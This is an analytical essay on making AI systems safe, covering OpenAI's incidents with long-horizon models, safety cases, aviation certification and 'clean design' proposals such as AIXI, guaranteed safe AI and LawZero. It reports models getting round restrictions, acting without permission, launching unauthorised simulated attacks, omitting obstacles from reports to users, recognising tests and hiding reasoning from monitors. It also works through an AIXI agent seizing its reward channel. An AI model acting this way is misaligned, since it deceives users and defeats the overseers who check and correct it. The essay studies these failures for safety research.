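OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one round of repairs to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that the existing tests had not covered, such as getting round restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on these incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the cases of misbehavior. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

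This is good evidence that people can repair a kludge after it fails, at least when it fails in a limited trial that someone is watching. OpenAI also found that improving a model's performance on tests derived from real incidents made it safer in actual use, and a piecemeal approach depends most on this result. But the company published this account on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The repairs concerned employees' use of one model, whereas the attack came from agents taking a hacking benchmark.

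thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a newsletter post, accepts that repeated releases and repairs can work if developers use them to find the underlying problem. If they only "patch the marginal issue over and over", he thinks they are sitting on a time bomb. A little algebra shows why the difference matters. Suppose that with each new model, developers remove a share f of the existing faults, and the changes they make introduce k new ones. The number of faults then settles at:

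k / f

If 10 new faults appear each round (k) and developers remove 80% of the existing ones (f), the number of faults settles at 12.5. Removing every existing fault each round would only lower it to 10. To reduce it much further, developers have to lower k, which means understanding why new faults keep appearing.

OpenAI made a test based on the Hugging Face attack and ran it without the models' usual protections. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of cases, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. Astra is much better at hacking, so it could complete more attacks even if it was no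 more inclined to start them. Still, its perfect score on a test modelled on one incident did not carry over to another kind of unauthorised attack.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool in October. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

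It had improved in another way, becoming less "lazy" when a task got hard. Mint describes OpenAI as having to choose between a more persistent model and one that stays within its authority. Jain said that for anything to do with safety and alignment, "there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This is the entanglement that Google's engineers had described in simpler systems. Developers do not have a separate control for each trait, whereas a person can be told to work harder without becoming less honest.

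Piecemeal safety worked here, since the tests found a fault and OpenAI gave up a planned release. The company then hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later models from it, and that decision is harder to assess. In a 2013 comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, Yudkowsky had warned against responding to an alarm this way. He thought alarms were useful because they could reveal an unsafe approach "early enough that you can still give up on it", but he expected people to correct the particular problem instead and announce that the AI was back on track. His warning was about a system far more powerful than Astra. Fixing the fault and testing again is sensible for an ordinary product, but it is hard to know when a model has stopped being one.

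OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November. By then it had ended a pause in training its most capable models, prompted by a separate incident, and had cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

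Its alignment did not improve in the same way. According to the company's safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. Problems with honest reporting had been one of the two reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at hiding its reasoning from monitors. thezvi concludes that level scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. That may be too strong, because test recognition has sometimes made models look worse than they are. But the increase in test recognition still gives the company less reason to trust a level score than it had with the previous model.

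When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Two weeks later, Kai Chen, the company's head of alignment research, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*).

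### What a safety case has to show

Test results alone don't show that a system is safe. Someone has to explain how they support that conclusion and which questions they leave open, and a safety case is a report that does this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument should be defensible, so critics must be able to challenge it.

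On the day it announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for such cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power is hard because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

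Under the guidelines, a developer should show that training does not reward bad behaviour, that the model cannot escape its training environment, and that someone will notice if it misbehaves. On rewards, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should have people and AI agents review the training data, and adjust the graders to penalise cheating. They should also measure how often a model recognises tests and set a level at which this blocks further progress. The automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since grading it could teach the model to hide what it is doing. To contain the model, developers should use recent versions of it to attack their own sandboxes. A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically and alert somebody on call.

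According to thezvi, the guidelines also require the company itself to obtain written dissents that imagine how the run might go wrong, get approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, be able to stop a run and return to an earlier version, and describe the risks that remain. He considers the list a great improvement on current practice, but does not think completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in particular about the habit of enumerating risks. A list of known risks does not address the risks nobody has listed. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the release or use of the finished model.

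The company that wants to train the model also writes the case that it is safe. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and publicly argued that AI companies are not nearly careful enough. Robinson also argued that new rules will not suffice unless the culture changes. A messy system makes this problem worse because, when nobody can derive the right conclusion from the design, more depends on the judgement of the people who weigh the evidence.

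### Certifying what nobody fully understands

Aviation offers some hope, because regulators certify airliners even though no single person understands everything in one. They generally require that any failure that would destroy the aircraft have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Flying the aircraft can't establish this in practice, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

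Engineers get to the figure by reasoning about parts. If an aircraft needs at least one of two hydraulic systems, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 10 billion, provided the failures are independent. The engineers then look for anything that could break both at once. They learned to take this seriously from accidents such as United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989. All three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems had lines running through the tail, and when the tail engine broke apart, the debris disabled all three.

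Certifiers usually judge software by how it was developed rather than by a failure rate, because software doesn't wear out like a pump. For the most critical programs, developers must trace each piece of code to a requirement that explains why it is there, and test the code against that requirement.

Aviation requires parts with known functions, known ways of failing, and a reason to believe they will fail independently, though it doesn't require complete understanding. A language model's weights have none of these three properties. No engineer can trace a weight to a design requirement, and the same weights contribute to honest reporting, persistence and stopping at the right time. Developers also have no diagram of the model to check for places where one failure could disable several backups at once, as it could in an aircraft whose three hydraulic lines all run through the tail.

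A developer can still make a credible safety case when safety depends on something people understand. If a model has no internet connection and no tools, the case can rest largely on the network hardware and on who reads the model's output, so the messiness of the weights hardly matters. OpenAI relies on this approach most during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. Such a case shows only that the system is contained, not that it is aligned, and it weakens as people give the system more access and more important work. For an agent with broad permissions, the case has to rest on what the model is inclined to do, and the evidence for that comes mainly from tests that may all miss the same problems.

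Aviation also has more time to learn from accidents. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so investigators can trace an accident to its cause and apply the lesson to every other aircraft of the same design. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, abandoned one successor before the end of that month and released another in November. OpenAI acknowledges that the evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

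## Could people build a cleaner design first?

A developer with a clean design could reuse much of the evidence for one model's safety when assessing the next, because it would know which properties had stayed the same. Several groups are trying to produce such a design, though they disagree about which part of the system most needs cleaning up. None has built anything that can compete with a frontier language model.

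### A theory before a machine

MIRI wanted a theory of how an intelligent agent reasons before anyone built one. In July 2015 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, explained that it chose problems by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. His example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. This version leaves out speed and human values, but nobody knew how to write the program.

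The program would have to build a model of the world from its observations, predict what would happen under different plans, and choose the plan whose predicted future contains the most diamond. The known brute-force method builds the model by treating every program up to some length as a hypothesis and keeping those that fit the observations. But each remaining hypothesis is a black box that predicts sensor readings. No part of it is labelled as carbon atoms, so the computer can't measure how much diamond a predicted future contains. Even if somebody labelled the atoms, the labels would have to stay accurate when the computer's model changed to represent atoms as protons, neutrons and electrons.

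Trained networks have made part of this look easier, since a language model learns a concept of diamond without anyone defining it. But the model's feature for diamond is only a detector, and if a computer searched billions of possible futures for the one that activated it most strongly, it might well find a future full of something other than diamonds. Nobody has the representation Soares needed, which would stay accurate under that kind of search.

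Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's programme in 2017. He agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had a description of it that made them confident it was aligned. But he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He gave a mature version of the theory about a 20% chance of helping significantly if little other alignment research took place, and about 10% once he allowed for the alternatives. The alternative he found most promising was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which is closer to what developers now do. Much of his hope for the theory rested on the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017, but so far it looks fairly similar.

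MIRI turned to new, engineering-heavy projects in 2017. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", and over the next two years MIRI supported its older theoretical work only on a smaller scale. By early 2024, he and Yudkowsky thought that people should find ways to raise their cognitive ability before attempting technical alignment.

### An agent in one equation

Even a complete theory of intelligence would not have to be a theory of safe intelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced an idealised agent called AIXI in 2000, and one equation specifies everything it does. At step k it takes the action

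aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might describe the whole environment, and U is a universal computer that runs q on the agent's actions. The last sum includes only the programs that reproduce every observation o and reward r so far, followed by one possible future. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program 10 bits longer has 1/1,024 of the weight. The bracket adds the rewards from now until the final step m. The alternating sums and maximums cover the steps in between, where the sums average over what the environment might send back and the maximums select the agent's best action at every later step.

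AIXI has no patches and no conflicting motives, and its recipe fits on one line. Nobody can run it, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and no computer can work out in general which of them will ever produce an output. (A rough approximation has learned to play a simplified Pac-Man.)

The trouble is that r is just a number that arrives through an input channel. Suppose AIXI can earn 0.6 per step by doing what its makers want. It could instead spend 100 steps earning nothing while it tries to take control of the channel, with a 90% chance of then receiving the maximum reward of 1 at every remaining step and a 10% chance of receiving nothing more. If N steps remain, cheating is better when:

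0.9 × (N − 100) > 0.6 × N

This is true whenever N is more than 300, so with a long enough future, even a risky takeover with major drawbacks is worth attempting. Soares made the same point about brute force in general. It works well for finding correct answers when a box scores them, but only if the box is indestructible. Otherwise, the highest-scoring plan is very likely to involve opening the box and altering it. AIXI would have to learn from its observations that such tampering was possible, but a powerful learner in a rich environment would probably learn this.

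The clean design has the advantage that people can find this fault by reading the equation, whereas developers of language models usually discover that a model cheats by catching it. People would still need something better to replace r, and the diamond problem shows how hard it is to write down even a very simple goal about the world.

### Proofs about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design that doesn't need the AI itself to be clean. The design adds a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, before anyone relies on the output.

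For example, an AI might propose doses for an insulin pump. The world model would describe how a dose changes blood sugar, with a range of values to cover differences between patients. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in the next day to be under one in a million. If the verifier can confirm this for every patient in the range, the pump follows the proposal. Otherwise, it falls back on a simple controller. The AI's learned internals can stay messy because the clean system around it checks each proposed dose, however the AI arrived at it.

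This approach suits pumps and aircraft because engineers can write down what matters about them. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the work gets harder as a system becomes more general. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a very detailed world model, because almost anything can affect whether advice does harm. Proving that it never gives advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

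A common objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

That is a reasonable answer, but it requires a very low error rate. With ε at 0.1%, the guarantee falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps. To keep it at 99% over the same number of steps, the model could be wrong at no more than about one step in 100,000. People would also have to establish what ε is, which brings back the problem of testing under conditions that may change.

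Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. But an AI carrying out such a plan only has to predict what happens along one path, while a verifier has to cover every path that leads to harm. People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible, and that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. Before handing someone a knife, a kitchen robot would then need a proof that nobody gets hurt whatever the person does with it. The robot could therefore never hand over a knife unless somebody ruled out the worst behaviour by assumption.

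Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has detailed enough data on the starting state of a human body, let alone a society, to connect those symbols to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

### What one verified kernel cost

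The best-known large proof about real software is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into reusable tools and methods.

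The team found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of them through testing and ordinary use. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 later withstood long attempts by professional attackers to break into real systems that used it, including a manned helicopter.

But the 2009 proof assumes that the compiler, hardware, start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code are correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The hardware assumption matters in practice because the Spectre attacks, published in 2018, extract secrets through a processor shortcut that such a proof does not cover.

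At the same ratio, a proof for an operating system kernel of 30 million lines would take nearly 70,000 person-years. The code that runs a language model can be shorter than seL4. The main obstacle there is that nobody can specify what a model's weights should do, the way the seL4 team could for every operation of the kernel. A flawless proof about the code would therefore only establish that it multiplies the numbers correctly.

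The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this line of work with £59 million, through a programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine learning for this because he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected.

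The agency moved the £18 million it had set aside for that team into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams can apply for money to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. This work may make the world's software much harder for a misaligned AI to break into, but it won't produce a cleaner AI.

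Some researchers hope a network can learn its own checkable model of the world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could refine a predictive model and a symbolic version of it together, so that people could prove properties of the symbolic version. The pieces exist in small systems, but combining them is still a proposal.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

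Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI without lasting goals. On 3 June 2025 he launched a nonprofit called LawZero to develop what he calls Scientist AI, as TIME reported in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Scientist AI as a system that generates theories to explain its observations and uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It would only be able to compute probabilities.

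*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal case that the predictor at the centre of this design is safe. The case starts with the training data. If a web page claims that a drug cures migraine, the dataset records only that a certain author wrote this on a certain date. Whether the drug works is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability as part of explaining why the author made the claim. This training should reward the predictor for working out what is true instead of imitating what people write, including what they write about their own goals.

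Training must also never depend on the effects of the predictions. Suppose a predictor's forecasts of bank runs can frighten depositors into starting one. If its makers kept whichever version was most accurate after release, they might select one that causes the runs it predicts. Bengio and colleagues therefore train and select the predictor using only a fixed dataset.

A separate program decides what to release, using the predictor's own estimate of harm. If p is the predicted chance of a given harm when the system gives an answer, and p₀ is the chance when it withholds the answer, the program calculates:

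log( p / (1 − p) ) − log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

The system withholds the answer if the result reaches a threshold. If answering would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the result is about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 would not answer.

The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of serious harm too far even with this check in place:

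P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues compare predictors that score equally well on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any score when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most their product, one in a billion.

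The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so what matters is whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because the predictor could cause a catastrophe only by underestimating the danger across many queries in a coordinated way, and nothing in training pushes it to do so. Experiments on emergent misalignment give some reason to doubt this. Training on insecure code changed something that many behaviours shared, and the model's answers went wrong together on subjects the training had not covered. Coordinated errors may therefore be much more common in neural networks than they would be if errors were independent. LawZero's training would leave out the rewards and much of the imitation that may cause such effects, but nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

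The predictor would still be a neural network, with internals as hard to read as any other's. LawZero's design makes the training method cleaner and tries to leave the system without motives. It relies on the theorem to ensure that the network's messy internals do no harm, but the theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. There is also no method yet for sorting claims from facts, only a list of requirements that the method must meet.

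Bengio's group also proposes using the predictor as a guard for more agentic AI. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter weaker than the system it protects can't reliably block every harmful prompt. Someone could hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the agent has time to solve and the filter doesn't. If the filter is as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. One answer is that people want agents to do things, and a predictor only estimates probabilities. Bengio himself said in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guard must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors. LawZero started with about $30 million and hoped to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale.

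LawZero does not appear to have published a trained Scientist AI. The experiments listed on its *Research* page tested whether existing models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect disturbances to their own activations. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the tests of the safety case's assumptions as proposals. In November 2026, Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had moved to shorter-term goals (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). It now wants to show that AI can be trained in a way that does not almost systematically lead to cheating.

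### Planning with a world model

Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company around his own approach, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. In the architecture he proposed in 2022, one network turns observations into an abstract state s, and another, f, predicts how an action a will change it. The system then searches for the actions that give the lowest total cost:

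minimise Σₜ C(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Part of the cost C is hard-wired, and another part is a network that learns to predict future costs. LeCun argues that such a system would be more controllable because designers could build guardrails into C, and every plan the system made would have to satisfy them.

This gives the goal a known place, which language models lack, so an operator can change what the system is trying to do without retraining it. But a rule like "don't injure anyone" applies to an abstract state that a network has learned, so another learned component has to recognise injuries in that state. A planner that searches hard for low costs will also tend to find states where that component is mistaken. And if the search works well, the system comes closer to AIXI, and to the clean goal-directedness that Carlsmith thought would make scheming easier. Such a planner would be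 easier to steer than a language model, but its behaviour would depend much more on whether C is right.

The approach is also far behind language models in general ability. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan a robot arm's movements in rooms it had never seen, and it successfully picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That was a good result for robotics, but language models were already writing software and proving theorems.

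### Networks trained to be readable

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao tried a more direct remedy for messy internals. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part not needed for a given task and examined the rest.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit detects the opening quotation mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that record to the place where the text ends. The circuit still works if the researchers delete the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task if they delete the circuit. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. This is close to a clean design in the original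 sense, since a person can read the mechanism and predict what it will do with new text.

Gao and colleagues estimated that these readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If the computing power behind leading models grows fourfold each year, a readable model trained with the same amount as a leading one would be 3.3 to 5 years behind (4^3.3 is about 100, and 4^5 is about 1,000). Unless readable models came to need less extra computing power, they would stay that far behind, and each answer would still take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power.

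Those figures come from tiny models, so the penalty could be different at frontier scale. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and readability, but the researchers had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also linked sparse models to ordinary ones to help explain how the ordinary ones work, which may be the more practical use.

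### Could the order change?

Builders of clean designs are behind partly because they have chosen a harder problem. Engineers have often built things before they had the theory to make them reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a deeper theory brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders could tolerate learning from collapses because each one destroyed only one bridge.

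A pause would let a clean design come first only if it were long enough and work on clean designs continued during it. If present methods were 3 years from AGI and a clean design were 15 years away, the pause would have to last at least 12 years. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in the autumn of 2026, but that pause was over by mid-November and was meant for adding safeguards to the existing kind of model. MIRI's proposed worldwide shutdown could last long enough, but governments would have to agree to it and enforce it.

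Bengio told CBS News that the urgent task is to stop the advance towards more capable systems, and that the most acute problem is the computing power used to train the next generation. Limiting that computing power would slow the leaders most. But it would also stop LawZero from training a guard as capable as the systems it is meant to watch, unless the rules made an exception for designs like LawZero's. Regulators would then have to decide which designs qualify before anyone has shown that any of them works.

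Regulation could help in a less drastic way, by making a clean design worth more. A company won't pay 100 times as much for a readable model if customers and regulators treat it like any other. Some companies would pay if the law required evidence that only a readable or verified system could provide, as it does for critical aircraft software. This would probably work best for narrow uses such as controlling a power grid, where somebody can write the specification. It would do much less about the general-purpose models that companies train and use internally.

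A stall in scaling would give slower approaches time and make investors more willing to try them. But it would not necessarily favour clean designs, because researchers would look for whatever restored progress. Sutton's "bitter lesson" suggests that they would choose methods that make good use of computing power, whether or not anyone could understand the resulting systems. There was little sign of a stall in 2026, and ARIA changed its programme because progress had been faster than it expected.

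The programmes to build cleaner designs now also depend on the systems they were meant to replace. ARIA's new tools are for fleets of AI agents that write proofs, and it cancelled its own machine learning work because it expected the leading companies to supply the agents. Ammann lists whether the companies' models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question. A pause before the agents are good enough would delay this work too.

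## Could AI systems turn a messy design into a clean one?

A more ambitious plan than using AI agents to write proofs is to have a messy AI design its own clean replacement while it is still too weak for its faults to be disastrous. Karnofsky leaned toward this kind of plan in 2013, when he suggested leaving many of the hardest problems until people had better AI tools. If the plan works, the first general-purpose systems can be kludges without doing much harm, because nobody has to rely on them for long.

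### Train, extract, prove, discard

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, set out the most detailed version. They begin with why neural networks are so much better at learning than ordinary programs. Training can improve a network in small steps, but changing one character of a program usually just breaks it, which leaves a search through an enormous number of candidates. Once training is over, though, Tegmark and Omohundro see a network as only one way of running a calculation, and think ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. Their plan follows from this:

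1. Train a network until it has found a good method for the task.
2. Extract what it has learned as ordinary code. The AI might explain its own method, as a physicist writes down a law of motion, or a second AI might work it out from the weights.
3. Write a specification of what the code must and must not do. People keep control of this step.
4. Have an AI prove that the code meets the specification, and check the proof with a simple program.
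5. Run the code and discard the network.

Tegmark and Omohundro would also build chips that run code only if it comes with such a proof. Guaranteed safe AI can leave a messy network in place and check its output, but they want to replace the network because they consider the insides of language models "far too messy" to verify easily.

The second step, replacing the network with code, looks weakest. It might lose nothing if the network has found a short algorithm. But a language model also stores a vast number of facts and exceptions, and code that captured them all might be too long for anyone to read. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to express everything it has learned as code may have to be an AGI already, and by then it could be too late.

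They also argue that proof is the only way to guarantee safety. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, which a powerful AI may find. But a system can be safe even though nobody can prove it, because a proof can exist that nobody is able to find or write down. Checking every state of a device with 300 bits of memory would settle whether it is safe, but the device has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

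### Programs from very small networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, automated the extraction for 62 simple tasks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024), such as adding binary numbers or keeping a running total. Their networks read lists of 10 or 20 items one at a time and carried forward a few numbers as memory.

Their software looked for the smallest network that did a task perfectly, simplified its weights without changing its answers, and searched for a pattern in its memory. Suppose the memory is one number that only ever takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these are all multiples of 1.5, so the memory fits the formula

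h = 1.5k + 0.2

where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The network is really storing a whole number. The software can then tabulate how k changes with each input and look for the simplest formula that gives the same table.

In the network that added binary numbers, the memory fell into four clusters, one for each combination of a digit to write down and a digit to carry. If x and y are the next two digits and c is the carry, the extracted program calculates:

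digit = x ⊕ y ⊕ c

new carry = 1 if x + y + c > 1, otherwise 0

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program adds by the method taught in school, which Claude 3.5 Haiku described but did not use. The researchers then proved, in a verification language called Dafny, that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test set.

Michaud and colleagues extracted correct programs for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, writing programs from examples, solved 30 tasks but failed 13 of those 32. The extraction software succeeded on binary addition but failed on addition in bases 3 to 7 and on finding the largest number so far. The networks had learned all these tasks perfectly, because the researchers had dropped any task the networks could not learn. Some extractions failed because the network stored a continuous quantity where the software expected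 whole numbers. The most memory any task needed was 81 numbers.

A correct program can also be unreadable. Without the simplifying step, the program that added up the last five numbers started from values such as 198, −11 and 483 and combined them in ways that didn't reveal its purpose. The simplified version stored five numbers and added them.

Nobody seems to have extracted a complete program from anything close to a language model since then. The circuits OpenAI found in its sparse transformers come nearest, but OpenAI had trained those models to be simple.

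### Proofs by the hundred

AI systems have improved much faster at writing proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American.

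Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. An AI that works on research problems can still make a sign error, but Lean rejects a proof that depends on one.

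AI systems can also prove things about software. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write code for each one and prove that the code met it. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust built for verification, and 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks were small programming problems, and the models did not have to write the specifications.

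People may not understand why a result is true even when the proof is correct. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI did not endorse the proofs and said human understanding was still necessary. Similarly, a program that nobody can follow may come with a flawless proof that it never deletes a file without permission. People could rely on it for that, but they could not predict anything else it would do, so it would not be a clean design.

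### Half a million lines in 11 days

The best recent evidence on rewriting a large system comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there and had early access to the model.

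Bun kept having memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Zig largely leaves programmers to avoid these errors, while Rust's compiler catches many of them, except in code marked "unsafe". The translation therefore did on a large scale what Tegmark and Omohundro want, though only for one kind of property. It put a program into a form where a machine can check something that used to depend on people's care.

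Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each change, and at least two others looked for faults in the change without seeing the first copy's reasoning. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. Bun also had a test suite that worked whatever language Bun was written in, with a million assertions about what Bun should do. Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June, and Willison found a version number in his own copy that supported this. Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" the change.

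Sumner estimated that the rewrite would have taken a small team a full year. Rewrites tend to overrun, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* warns that a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years. Claude's work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

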